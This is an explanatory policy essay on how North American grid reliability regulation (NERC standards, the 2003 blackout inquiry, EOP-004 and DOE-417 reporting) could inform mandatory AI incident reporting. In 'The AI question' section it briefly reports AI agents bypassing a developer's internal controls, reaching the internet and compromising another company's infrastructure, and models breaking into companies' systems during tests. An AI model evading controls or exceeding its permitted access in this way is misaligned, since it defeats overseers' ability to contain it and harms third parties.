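# What electric grid reliability regulation offers for mandatory AI incident reporting

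## The power grid, its regulators and the question about AI

Electric grid reliability regulation in North America is a set of binding rules meant to keep local failures from becoming regional blackouts. The rules apply to companies that run the bulk power system, which includes power plants and high-voltage transmission lines but not local distribution wires. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-based non-profit, writes and enforces the rules, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, approves them and oversees NERC. Grid companies must report serious disturbances quickly, and a slower process is used to work out what went wrong and share the lessons.

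Governments now face a similar design problem with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers studying how AI incident reporting might work have mostly looked to other industries. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, drew lessons from nine: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The electric grid is not among them, although its mandatory rules have been in force since June 2007 and have a long record, some of it poor.

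### Keeping supply and demand equal

Load is the power that customers are drawing at a given moment, and generation is the power that plants are producing. Engineers measure both in megawatts. A megawatt is a million watts, enough to run about a thousand toasters, and a typical American nuclear reactor produces about a thousand megawatts. Megawatts measure a rate, like litres per minute, so a megawatt figure gives the size of an outage at one moment but not how long it lasted.

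Storing large amounts of electricity is still expensive, though battery capacity is growing fast, so power plants must mostly produce electricity at the instant customers use it. The grid's frequency shows whether supply matches demand. Alternating current in North America normally completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz. The frequency rises when power plants generate more than customers use and drops when they generate less. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) compares this to the water level in a tank with an open tap above and an open drain below. Small changes are normal, but large ones make generators spin at the wrong speed, which can damage turbine blades. If the frequency falls very low, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to save the rest of the system, which engineers call load shedding.

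Much of the balancing happens before anyone can act. The heavy spinning parts of power plants resist changes in speed, which briefly slows the disturbance. Then a device on each generator, called a governor, adjusts the force on the turbine within a fraction of a second. These responses happen across a whole interconnection, which is a group of power systems that run in step with one another. North America has four. If a large generator in Kentucky fails, the frequency dips from Miami to Toronto, and generators owned by companies with no connection to the failed plant raise their output to cover the gap.

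### How one failed line becomes a blackout

Electricity flows along every path open to it, and more of it takes the easier paths. Operators have no valve to send it one way rather than another. So when a line trips, meaning a protective switch disconnects it, its power moves at once onto the remaining lines. The extra current heats them, and because heating rises with the square of the current, a line carrying double the current gives off four times the heat. The hot metal expands and the line sags. If it sags into a tree, it short-circuits and trips too, which shifts still more power onto the lines that are left.

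The central operating rule of the industry, the N-1 criterion, requires operators to run the system so that it can lose its single most important line or generator and stay within safe limits. After a failure, they have at most 30 minutes to return to a state in which the system could survive the next one. Suppose three identical lines bring power into a city, each carrying 600 megawatts and able to carry 1,000. If one fails, the other two carry 900 each and customers are unaffected. If a second fails, the remaining line would have to carry 1,800 and would soon fail too. After the first failure, operators would therefore have to cut the flow into the city from 1,800 megawatts to 1,000, by raising the output of plants inside the city or, as a last resort, by cutting off some customers.

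Protective equipment can make matters worse. A relay is a device that measures conditions on a line and disconnects it when high current and low voltage suggest a short circuit. A badly overloaded line can give the same readings without a short circuit. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official 2004 inquiry, this happened in August 2003 to the Ohio line whose loss set off the largest blackout in North American history. Within about seven minutes of that line's loss, more than 500 generating units had shut down. The investigators concluded that people can prevent a cascade and restore power afterwards, but cannot stop one once it has started.

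Each grid company therefore depends on the care of companies it does not control. A utility that neglects tree trimming saves money, but the cost of a resulting blackout may fall mostly on its neighbours. First and Faugust (2025), in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model*, quote former NERC president R. Sergel, who described the grid as "only as strong as its weakest link". For decades the industry hoped that this mutual dependence and peer pressure would make companies follow voluntary rules. The 2003 blackout ended that hope, and in 2005 Congress passed a law making the rules mandatory.

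### Who does what

NERC drafts reliability standards, the binding rules for grid companies, and enforces them. FERC approves each standard or sends it back. It can order NERC to produce a standard on a given subject, but it cannot write the text itself. Six Regional Entities monitor the companies in their areas and enforce the standards on NERC's behalf. A registered entity is a company that NERC has listed as bound by the standards.

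The more than 1,400 registered entities do different jobs. FERC counts about 1,054 that operate generators, 174 that operate transmission lines, and 101 "balancing authorities", which keep load and generation equal within a defined area. Sixteen reliability coordinators oversee them, each with staff who monitor a wide region and can give orders in an emergency. One company may hold several of these roles. Canada's provinces regulate reliability within their own borders, and many also work with NERC.

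First and Faugust, lawyers at FERC, describe the arrangement as industry self-regulation with significant federal oversight, and trace its design to the stock exchanges. An industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members under government supervision is called a self-regulatory organisation. Members of NERC's board must not have financial ties to the companies it regulates, but those companies must have fair representation in choosing the board. How well that balance works is disputed.

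The 2005 law makes it an offence to break a reliability standard, but not to have a blackout. A company can lose a great deal of load without breaking a standard, so reporting an outage does not mean admitting an offence, though the inquiry that follows may find a violation.

### Notification and event analysis

The term "incident reporting" covers two activities. A notification is a short, fast, mandatory report that an event has happened. Event analysis is the slower inquiry into what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat.

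The instructions companies receive treat notification and analysis differently. ReliabilityFirst's *Event Analysis & Reporting*, a web page from the Regional Entity for an area that includes Ohio, sets a notification deadline of 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later. Of the analysis that follows, ReliabilityFirst writes, "we encourage participation". Texas RE's *Reliability 201*, training material from the Regional Entity in Texas, places analysis after notification and starts it with a decision about how serious the event was. Under NERC's *ERO Event Analysis Process* (2019), the company recommends the initial category, and the process ends once any useful lessons have gone out to the industry. (ERO stands for electric reliability organization, the 2005 law's term for NERC's role.) According to *Event Analysis*, from MRO, the Regional Entity for much of the Midwest,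 the analysis is meant to produce root causes, corrective actions, and lessons that other companies can use.

Analysis is slow because the causes are hard to establish. The task force on the 2003 blackout took three months to publish its interim findings, and its computer reconstruction still did not cover the last two minutes of the cascade when its final report came out the following year. If a regulator requires a form filed within a day to explain the causes, the answers will be guesses.

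AI policy has not settled how much detail about causes an initial incident report should include. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several proposed reporting forms. On the European Commission's form, the initial report covers only what went wrong and the likely cause, and root causes are left to a final report. The form from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, includes detailed causal categories from the start. The grid's practice is much closer to the Commission's.

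### Harm and near miss

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, along with harm events, in which someone or something was harmed.

Suppose the three lines into the city described earlier each carry only 300 megawatts on a mild evening, and two of them fail. The last line then carries 900 megawatts, which is within its limit, and no customer loses power. On a hot afternoon, the same two failures would have blacked out the city. A record that counts only customers who lose power would omit the mild evening's failures, even though only the weather was different.

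Grid definitions partly cover such cases. Texas RE defines an event by its consequences for the safe and reliable operation of the plant or system, without mentioning injury or lost property. By contrast, Sidhu and colleagues found that most AI policy definitions, including the one in the European Union's AI Act, depend on harm that has already occurred, while California's law on frontier AI adds one narrow kind of event that need not have hurt anyone. They also found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of AI near misses, although older high-risk industries routinely run such systems.

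### What reporting is for

Some reports are meant to bring immediate help. Under the operating policies of 2003, a company in trouble, or expecting it, had to tell neighbouring systems, even if it would take one more failure to threaten the wider grid. Such a warning is useful only if it arrives while operators can still adjust their generators. A notification filed the next day is too late to stop a cascade, but it may still help people restore power or notice that several companies have suffered the same attack.

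Reports used for learning can be slower than other reports, but they need to be more candid. Investigators want the people responsible to tell them about the alarm that nobody checked or the setting that an engineer got wrong. Several works, including *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), point out that some reporting systems in other fields accept anonymous or confidential reports for this reason. The California report also cites aviation, where voluntary reporters get limited immunity from enforcement. A safe harbour is a promise that a candid report will not be used, or will count less, against the company that files it.

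Accountability means using reports to find out who broke a rule and to make them fix it or pay. This conflicts with learning. Wei and Heim argue that a voluntary channel leading straight to a regulator with the power to fine will not attract many honest reports. They found that systems serving both purposes are rare, and suggest building separate ones. NERC has done so for security threats, running an information-sharing centre for the industry that is organisationally separate from its enforcement staff. For ordinary disturbances, however, the same Regional Entities that help a company analyse an event also check whether it followed the standards. It is hard to establish whether companies hold back information as a result.

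### The AI question

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic has reported that some of its Claude models broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. In a Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no general federal duty in the United States to disclose such behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. California, New York and the European Union have passed narrower reporting laws, and bills are pending in Congress. Legislators have to decide which events count, how soon developers must report them, to whom, and what should happen next, all questions that grid regulators have had to answer.

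The loss of a big power plant shows up on every frequency meter in the interconnection, whether or not its owner reports it, but a model that misbehaves on its developer's own servers may leave no trace that outsiders can see. Detection is patchy even inside a company. One analysis of generative AI cloud services, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of incidents.

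### What the evidence can show

The rules specify what a company must report, to whom and by when, but reading them does not show whether companies comply. To check compliance, researchers compare the official reports with another record of the same events. One aviation study of this kind estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reaching the regulator's reporting systems. The method can detect underreporting, meaning incidents missing from the official record because the rules exclude them, nobody noticed them or companies did not report them. It cannot find an event that is missing from both records, and it seldom shows why a report is missing.

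Enforcement records list the violations that regulators found and the penalties they imposed. A short list may mean that companies behaved well or that inspectors looked in the wrong places. Following up old recommendations shows failure more clearly than success. If an inquiry identifies a fault and the same fault helps cause the next blackout, the industry did not learn the lesson. A decade without a large blackout is weaker evidence that it did, because large blackouts are rare anyway. Legal and policy argument can show what incentives a rule creates and who can change it, but not how companies respond in practice. The AI laws are too new to have a long record, so they have to be judged by a few incidents in 2026.

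Where grid reliability improved, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from mandatory reporting. The 2005 law introduced reporting duties, audits, penalties and technical standards at nearly the same time, and there is no second North American grid without mandatory reporting for comparison.

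## How blackouts led to mandatory reliability rules

Most of the rules that became binding in 2007 were revised versions of rules that utilities had written for themselves. First and Faugust recount that utilities formed an informal committee in 1962 to write voluntary "operating guides" for companies whose transmission lines were connected. The first of the major regional blackouts happened in 1965.

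On the evening of 9 November 1965, a relay disconnected one of five lines carrying power from a hydroelectric plant in Ontario towards Toronto. The other four overloaded and tripped within seconds. About 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States lost power, some of them for 13 hours. The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, recommended a national council to coordinate the industry, and in June 1968 the utilities founded the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which has since changed its name twice but kept the acronym.

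### Rules by consent

When NERC began, its member organisations submitted their own criteria for running the grid safely, and NERC combined them into a common set. It had no power to punish companies that ignored the common criteria, so they faced only complaints from their neighbours.

Voluntary compliance suited the electric industry of 1968. Most utilities were regional monopolies that recovered their costs through regulated prices, so a company that spent money on tree trimming or spare capacity did not lose customers to a rival that skimped. Utilities also dealt with one another year after year and relied on one another in emergencies. Peer pressure can be strong under those conditions.

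The next disaster did not change the arrangement. On 13 July 1977, lightning struck transmission lines north of New York City. Over the next hour, operators at Consolidated Edison, the city's utility, did not cut off enough customers to relieve the remaining lines, and the whole system collapsed. About nine million people lost power, some for more than a day. FERC published an inquiry in 1978, but in 1980 a NERC engineering committee was still discussing whether to frame its criteria as rules or let each region adopt them by consensus.

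In the summer of 1996, two large blackouts hit western North America within six weeks of each other. In the larger one, on 10 August, lines in the Pacific Northwest sagged into trees, and the cascade that followed cut off about 28,000 megawatts of load. An automatic protection scheme was out of service at the time. It would have kept the loss below 7,200 megawatts, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The western regional council started a compliance programme in 1997, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 11*, but NERC's own rules stayed voluntary.

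### A draft law without a vote

By then, the conditions that had made peer pressure work were disappearing. Congress had opened wholesale electricity to more competition in 1992. Independent generators and power traders joined the grid, and companies that had cooperated as neighbours began to compete for sales. Competition gives a company a reason to spend less on reliability than its rivals and to keep information about its system private.

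In January 1997 the US Department of Energy convened an advisory panel, which by July was urging Congress to give FERC clear authority over a self-regulating reliability organisation. That December a panel set up by NERC, the industry's own reliability body, reached much the same conclusion. It wanted NERC to set and enforce mandatory standards, with an independent board and government oversight.

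NERC had something to gain from this, and it reorganised itself within about a year, partly so that the government would choose it for the new role. But others supported the change too. When NERC's board approved a draft law in February 1999, the backers included associations of private utilities, public utilities, rural cooperatives and large industrial customers, along with the energy trader Enron.

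The drafting had taken a while because the parties disagreed about how much the regions could do for themselves and how to divide authority between Washington and the states. The agreed text went into several bills to restructure the electricity industry, including the Clinton administration's. None of them passed, probably in part because a technical measure with wide support had to wait for agreement on much more contentious ones. Federal reports in 2001 and 2002 again found voluntary compliance inadequate, but Congress still did not act.

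### 14 August 2003

The day was hot in Ohio, but not unusually so. FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, had a peak load of 12,165 megawatts, about 1,100 below its record. The task force's engineers later reconstructed the state of the system at 3:05 p.m. and found that it could have survived any one of more than 800 single failures. An hour later, its collapse could no longer be prevented.

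Monitoring of the grid failed before operators lost control of it. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, used software that estimated the state of the grid every five minutes and tested the effects of possible failures. Around midday the software produced a bad result, and an analyst turned off its automatic trigger to find the fault. The analyst fixed the fault but forgot to turn the trigger back on before going to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40, but the software failed again because it was treating a line in southern Ohio as live after a tree had put it out of service. It did not work normally until 16:04.

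A 597-megawatt FirstEnergy generating unit on Lake Erie shut down at 13:31. The grid could still withstand another failure, but with less margin, and the company's operators did not run the analysis that would have shown how much remained. Their alarm software stopped shortly after 14:14. Nothing in the control room indicated this, so the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was running normally. The main server failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. The system automatically paged the company's computer engineers, who restarted the main server. The investigators found no sign that the engineers told the operators about the failures or the restart, and the engineers did not learn until 15:42 that the alarms had stopped working.

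Other people phoned FirstEnergy with clues. At 14:32 American Electric Power, the utility to the south, called to say that a shared line, Star–South Canton, had tripped and reconnected. A FirstEnergy operator had no matching alarm and dismissed the report.

Three major lines then failed in 36 minutes, each because it touched a tree:

| Time | Line | Load, as a share of its emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
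| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

None of the lines was overloaded. The investigators concluded that the trees had grown too tall, so the usual account of sagging wires is a little misleading. A trimming crew working nearby saw the tree contact on the Hanna–Juniper line.

Each line failure shifted more power onto the remaining lines, and a network of smaller lines began to fail as well. The last chance to stop the blackout passed at 16:05:57, when the Sammis–Star line tripped. The task force calculated that cutting off customers using 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before then would have prevented it. That was more than a fifth of the area's load, and it was hard for an operator to order on an afternoon that seemed normal. FirstEnergy had no automatic equipment to do it and did not try to do it by hand.

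Over the next few minutes, lines tripped across Ohio and Michigan, cutting off the usual routes for power to Detroit and Cleveland. Power instead surged from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario and around Lake Erie. Relays between Pennsylvania and New York responded to the surge as if it were a short circuit and disconnected the lines. That left the north-east as an electrical island with too few generators for its load, and it broke into smaller islands. Generation and load balanced in most of New England and the Maritime provinces, which kept their power. Much of the rest went dark, and the cascade had ended by 16:13.

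The blackout hit an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load in eight states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States went without power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the U.S. cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

### What the investigators blamed

The task force put the causes into four groups. FirstEnergy did not understand how weak its system was around Cleveland and Akron, did not know what was happening that afternoon, and had let trees grow into its lines. The organisations responsible for overseeing the wider region, including MISO, did not help effectively. NERC identified seven violations of its rules. For example, FirstEnergy did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of the first line failure, and did not warn its neighbours.

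The rules were also at fault. NERC had no standard for trees near power lines. FirstEnergy trimmed on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry, but consultants who studied its practices concluded that the industry norm was inadequate. NERC's audits were patchy, and a company that failed one had no obligation to fix anything. Because NERC's members voted on the standards, the task force said that vague standards reflected "at least as much on the industry community" as on NERC.

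The investigators believed that if companies had followed the existing requirements, the blackout would either not have happened or not have spread beyond FirstEnergy's area. That seems right for the 30-minute rule. But no rule covered the trees, so a law that only made the 2003 rulebook mandatory would have left one of the main causes unaddressed. Some speakers at the public hearings wanted to go further than binding rules and blamed the move to competitive markets. The task force did not accept that competition had been a primary cause, but it asked for an independent study of the question.

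It made 46 recommendations and ranked one above the rest, which was that Congress should make compliance with reliability standards mandatory and enforceable.

### Section 215

Congress took another 16 months to act. On 8 August 2005 it passed the Energy Policy Act, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. According to First and Faugust, the new section copied almost word for word the text that NERC had agreed with the industry in 1999.

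Section 215, in Title 16 (Conservation) of the U.S. Code, allows FERC to certify a single organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. That organisation must have an independent board and spread its costs among electricity users.

All "users, owners and operators of the bulk-power system" must comply. FERC had mainly regulated the prices and terms of private utilities, but the new law also covered city-owned utilities, rural cooperatives and federal power agencies that had been outside most of its authority. Alaska and Hawaii are exempt, and the section does not let FERC or NERC order anyone to build a power plant or a transmission line.

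NERC may fine a company after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing. It then files the case with FERC, and the penalty cannot take effect until the 31st day after filing. The company has 30 days to ask FERC for a review. The penalty must be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and take account of the company's efforts to correct it. FERC can also impose penalties itself, even on a company that is only about to break a standard.

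The maximum penalty applies to each violation for each day it lasts. FERC set it at $1,584,648 in 2025, while NERC's guidelines, last updated in 2021, list $1,291,894. At FERC's figure, a violation lasting 30 days could in theory cost a company about $47.5 million.

### The first 83 standards

NERC began writing measurable standards before the law passed. By November 2004, according to its own list of milestones, it had turned its old operating policies into 90 such standards. These took effect in April 2005 but were still voluntary. In April 2006, three months before FERC certified it, NERC submitted 107 standards for approval.

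FERC's staff found many problems with the 107 reliability standards NERC had proposed, and about 50 organisations sent in comments. In March 2007, FERC issued Order No. 693, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), which approved 83 of the standards and left the other 24 pending until NERC supplied more information. The order also required significant improvements to 56 of the 83.

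FERC made some standards binding even though it had declared them inadequate, because sending a weak one back would have left no binding standard until NERC produced a better one. Companies were also already following most of these standards voluntarily. To soften the change, FERC told NERC and the Regional Entities to concentrate at first on the most serious violations. The standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007, and Power Magazine's *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?* counts the mandatory era from that date.

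NERC's definition of the grid generally began at lines of 100 kilovolts. FERC proposed to cover more, but after cities objected that this would burden hundreds of small utilities with little effect on reliability, it kept NERC's definition for the time being while maintaining that its legal authority reached further. To determine which companies had to comply, NERC drew up a register with size thresholds, such as individual generators above 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts), and a catch-all for any company that matters to reliability, whatever its size.

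### One standard, from draft to approval

The standard on trees shows how the procedure works. The task force had asked for enforceable rules on clearing vegetation around power lines. NERC publishes such a request for comment, and a drafting team of mostly industry experts writes the text, publishes it, collects objections and revises it.

The industry then votes. At the time, anyone with a stake could join the pool of voters for a particular standard. NERC counted the votes by segment, such as transmission owners, generators and large customers, so that the most numerous kind of company could not win on numbers alone. For a standard to pass, three-quarters of the pool had to vote, and two-thirds of the weighted total had to be in favor. NERC's board adopted the tree standard in February 2006, and it went to FERC with the others that April.

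NERC writes the standards, and FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order a new one. People have long argued over whether the industry should write its own standards. Under Section 215, FERC may approve a standard only if it finds the standard just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition.

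FERC approved the tree standard and ordered changes to it at the same time. The standard generally covered only lines of 200 kilovolts and above, and FERC wanted it to include lower-voltage lines that also mattered to reliability. One of the lines that trees knocked out in August 2003 was a 138-kilovolt line. But FERC could only describe the problem and suggest a remedy. In Order 693, it accepted that NERC could answer any of its directives with a different solution if NERC showed that the solution was at least as effective. The standard went back through a drafting team, another round of ballots and NERC's board. FERC approved the revised version in March 2013, six years after asking for it and nearly ten after the blackout.

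### How long it took

The first enforceable standards came nine and a half years after NERC's panel made its recommendation in December 1997. The text of the law was agreed six and a half years before Congress passed it. Congress passed the law two years after the 2003 blackout, and the standards became enforceable nearly four years after the blackout.

On this record, a disaster alone was not enough to bring mandatory rules. The blackouts of 1965, 1977 and 1996 led to a voluntary council, an inquiry and a regional compliance programme, but no binding national rules. In 2003, by contrast, a draft law with broad industry support was already in Congress, and an official inquiry traced the blackout partly to companies breaking rules that nobody could enforce. Expert panels, federal reports and a wide coalition had produced the draft without a disaster on the scale of 2003, but they had not got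 it passed. Without their work, passing a law would probably have taken longer than the two years it did.

This is one case, and its causes are hard to separate. The 1997 panels met soon after the western blackouts, which may have influenced even the draft, although First and Faugust put more weight on competition. Congress might also have eventually passed the reliability text in a large energy bill without the 2003 blackout. The pattern need not repeat elsewhere, since California, New York and the European Union passed their AI reporting laws without an AI disaster comparable to that blackout.

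## What grid companies must report, and how fast

Order 693 made two reporting standards binding in 2007, one for disturbances and one for sabotage. In 2013 FERC replaced both with a single emergency preparedness and operations (EOP) standard, EOP-004-2. Companies now follow NERC's revised version, EOP-004-4, which FERC approved in *Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards* (2018).

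NERC's *Event Reporting* applies to seven kinds of registered entity, including reliability coordinators, power plant owners and local distribution companies. Each company must keep a written plan that lists the types of event it must report and the organisations it will notify. These always include NERC, and may include the Regional Entity, the reliability coordinator and the police. The company must report an event within 24 hours of recognising that it meets a reporting threshold, or by the end of its next business day (4 p.m. local time), whichever is later.

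The report is a short form. The company gives a contact person and the time of the event, marks whether the event began in its own system (yes, no or unknown) and ticks a box for the type of event. A written description is optional, and the form has no field for the cause.

NERC grades violations by how late or incomplete the reporting was. A report up to a day late falls in the lowest of four severity levels, and one more than three days late, or never sent, falls in the highest. NERC grades the written plan on a separate scale, and leaving out one applicable type of event is a violation even if the company has never had such an event.

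### The thresholds

Most of the triggers are quantities that a control room already measures:

| Event | Threshold in EOP-004-4 |
|---|---|
| Deliberate load shedding in an emergency, manual or automatic | 100 megawatts |
| Uncontrolled loss of load for 15 minutes or more | 300 megawatts if the company's peak demand the year before was at least 3,000; otherwise 200 |
| Loss of generation within one minute | 2,000 megawatts in the Eastern, Western and Quebec interconnections; 1,400 in Texas |
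| Part of the grid separates and runs as an island | 100 megawatts |
| System-wide voltage reduction, which lowers demand a little | 3% |
| Abnormal voltage on a facility in an emergency | 10% from normal for 15 minutes |
| Unexpected loss of transmission facilities in one disturbance | Three facilities |
| Control centre evacuated, or unable to monitor or control the grid, or to communicate | 30 minutes |

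Some reporting triggers have no numerical threshold. For example, a company must report a public appeal to use less electricity in an emergency, or the complete loss of outside power to a nuclear plant.

The list covers some near misses, because several of these events can happen without any customer losing power. For example, a control centre that cannot monitor the grid for half an hour must report it. But fixed thresholds also exclude events that fall just short of them. A large utility that loses 290 megawatts of load for an hour has nothing to report under that heading, while a small one must report a loss of 200 megawatts.

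The standard also names who must report each type of event. The balancing authority, not the plant owner, must report a loss of generation. That makes sense when several plants fail together, because only the balancing authority sees the total loss.

### Why the clock starts at recognition

Much grid equipment is in remote, unattended places. If someone damages a substation on a Friday night and a crew finds the damage on Monday, a 24-hour deadline counted from the damage would pass before the company knew of it. NERC argued that making companies watch all their equipment constantly would waste resources, and FERC (2013) agreed that it was clearer and more rational to count from when the company recognizes the event.

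The drawback of a recognition rule is that a company that notices a problem later gets more time to report it, and EOP-004 itself does not require anyone to look for problems. In August 2003, FirstEnergy's computer engineers took nearly an hour and a half to learn that the alarm software had failed. Under a recognition rule, any duty to report that failure would have begun only when someone noticed it.

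NERC requires a company to report only what it knows when it files. In severe weather, or when several events happen at once, a company that cannot finish a written report in time may notify the recipients with whatever information it has. The investigation comes later, under NERC's event analysis programme. The standard that EOP-004-2 replaced had covered both reporting and analysing disturbances. The 2013 change separated reporting, which a company can do in a few minutes, from analysis, which may take months, so nobody has to explain or admit a mistake the day after it happened.

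### Why the rule does not define sabotage

Earlier reporting standards were vaguer. The 2007 sabotage standard required companies to report sabotage without making clear what counted as sabotage. When FERC approved the standard, it directed NERC to define the term further, give guidance on which events should trigger a report, and set a time limit for contacting the authorities. NERC's *Disturbance Reporting* (2005), the voluntary version of the disturbance standard that took effect in April 2005, lists both "Measures" and "Compliance" as "Not specified", so an auditor could not have worked out from it what evidence a company needed to show.

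In April 2009 PJM Interconnection, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, asked NERC to revise the sabotage standard. The drafting team decided not to define sabotage because it thought a definition could be ambiguous and "inherently subjective".

Whether damage counts as sabotage depends on motive, and a technician who finds a cut fence and a damaged transformer cannot tell whether the culprit was a copper thief or someone trying to black out a city. The team therefore replaced the word "sabotage" with a list of observable events. Under the current version, an owner must report damage to its facility from "actual or suspected intentional human action" and any suspicious device or activity there. It must report a theft only if the theft degrades the facility's normal operation.

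Order 693 had given NERC latitude in how to respond, and FERC accepted the list as an equally effective answer to its order. The list still leaves room for judgement, since engineers may disagree about whether someone is acting suspiciously or is just a lost hiker. But suspecting that someone acted on purpose is much easier than establishing why, and a company can do it within a day. An AI reporting rule that depended on whether a model had "intended" to deceive its developer would also require establishing motive, which would probably be even harder.

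### The Department of Energy's form

The Department of Energy imposes a second reporting duty through its *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report*, long known as Form OE-417 and now as DOE-417. This duty rests on a different law, the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which is three decades older than section 215. The department uses the form to respond to emergencies and compile monthly public statistics, and as a basis for investigations after severe or repeated failures.

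Balancing authorities, reliability coordinators, electric utilities and some generating companies must file Form DOE-417. This includes companies in Alaska and Hawaii, which are exempt from NERC's standards, and in Puerto Rico and other US territories.

The form has 27 criteria with four deadlines for the first report:

- One hour, for nine criteria. They include a physical attack that causes major interruptions, the shedding of 100 megawatts of load, and the uncontrolled loss of 300 megawatts for 15 minutes.
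- Six hours, for four criteria, including the loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour and fuel shortages that could affect supply.
- The end of the next calendar day, for an attempt to break into important grid computer systems.
- 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later, for the other 13, most of which match event types in EOP-004.

The one-hour and six-hour limits run from the incident, but the last deadline runs from when the incident is recognized. An operator in the middle of an emergency may phone the department and send the form afterwards. Within 72 hours the company must file a final report, unless it has sent an interim update. The final report describes the event and, where appropriate, its cause, the damaged equipment and any preliminary findings.

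The department treats the first part of the form as public, including the place and time, the megawatts and number of customers affected, and the boxes ticked for cause, impact and action taken. For cyber incidents, the company can claim an exemption that keeps its name and address confidential. The department withholds the narrative as far as freedom-of-information law allows, for example to protect trade secrets or details of critical infrastructure. It may still give the information to other federal agencies, congressional committees or a court.

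A company that does not file faces a civil penalty of up to $12,531 a day for each violation, less than 1% of the maximum penalty for violating a NERC standard. Knowingly making a false statement on the form is a crime.

### One form for two duties

A company that must file the Department of Energy's form can send it to NERC in place of NERC's own form. Boxes at the end of the form let the company authorise the department to send copies to NERC, the industry's security information centre and the federal cybersecurity agency. If the company ticks the NERC box, the department emails the whole form to NERC. Companies can also use this method for reports under CIP-008, the separate standard for cyber incidents.

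The merger is not quite complete. The department's instructions list 14 criteria that satisfy EOP-004. They omit public appeals, voltage reductions and islanding, which are all on NERC's list, even though NERC accepts the department's form. The department also takes no responsibility for whether its emails arrive, so a careful company confirms that they did. ReliabilityFirst asks companies in its region to send it a copy directly.

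The deadlines still differ. Suppose a utility with a peak demand of 5,000 megawatts loses control of part of its system at 3 p.m. on a Friday, and customers using 350 megawatts are without power for 20 minutes. The utility notices at once. Its first report to the department is due by 4 p.m. that day. Its final report, with the full narrative, is due by 3 p.m. on Monday, an hour before its tick-box report to NERC. The utility would probably send the first form to both, since it gains nothing by waiting.

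### The 2013 dispute

In March 2013, while FERC was reviewing the merged standard, seven grid operators asked it to reject the standard and consider retiring the two already in force. They ran the grids of California, Texas, Ontario, New England, New York, much of the Midwest and part of the southern plains. FERC considered their filing even though it came a month after the deadline. They had made similar points while NERC was drafting the standard.

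The operators' main argument was legal. Section 215 defines a reliability standard as a requirement to provide for reliable operation of the grid. The operators argued that reporting is "an ex post activity", which happens after the event and can only help in future, and that as record-keeping it did not belong among rules that carry penalties. They also said the requirements duplicated other federal rules and exposed companies to needless liability and work.

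FERC replied that future benefits were enough to justify a mandatory rule. An early report can show how far an event extends, so a company can get help from others in the industry or from agencies that would not otherwise have known about it. A pattern of minor events can also reveal a fault before it causes something worse. FERC pointed out that it had already approved standards on staff training and long-range planning, which do not govern real-time operations either. It also said that NERC had limited duplication by accepting the department's form.

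As a fallback, the operators argued that any reporting standard should cover only events that other parties could still act to limit, such as vandalism, and that reports should go only to those able to act. FERC doubted that companies could readily identify such events, and thought that asking them to try would cause confusion and might lose information about those same events.

The seven operators also objected to having to report damage to a facility that leads to action to avoid an emergency. They said operators take steps to avoid emergencies every day, often without knowing whether damaged equipment is the reason. FERC answered that the 24 hours start only when a company recognizes the event, so a company that does not know has not yet missed the deadline. The operators also called the 24-hour limit too strict, and FERC replied that the form requires only limited information and no investigation.

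FERC made the stronger argument about scope, because a company in the first hours of an event cannot easily judge who else could use the news. Its argument about benefits was weaker, because the order gave no example of a report that had brought help or exposed a pattern. FERC also did not separately answer the point about liability, although a duty with penalties does create a new way to break the law. The operators conceded that the new standard was better than the two it replaced.

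### Solar farms under the threshold

Fixed reporting thresholds go out of date when the grid changes. Solar farms, batteries and most wind farms connect through inverters, which convert their output to grid-compatible alternating current. A single fault can make many of these plants cut their output at once. NERC (2024) counted 11 such losses above 500 megawatts in about three and a half years, and noted that several widespread solar losses had fallen below the generation-loss reporting threshold in EOP-004. NERC's project on these losses began after two disturbances in Texas in May and June 2021.

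NERC also lost evidence because of the missing reports. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard EOP-004-5* (2023) explains that NERC could not ask plants for data until the reliability coordinator had sent in a brief report, and by then some plants had overwritten their recordings. Fast notification can therefore help preserve evidence, a kind of benefit that FERC had not cited in 2013.

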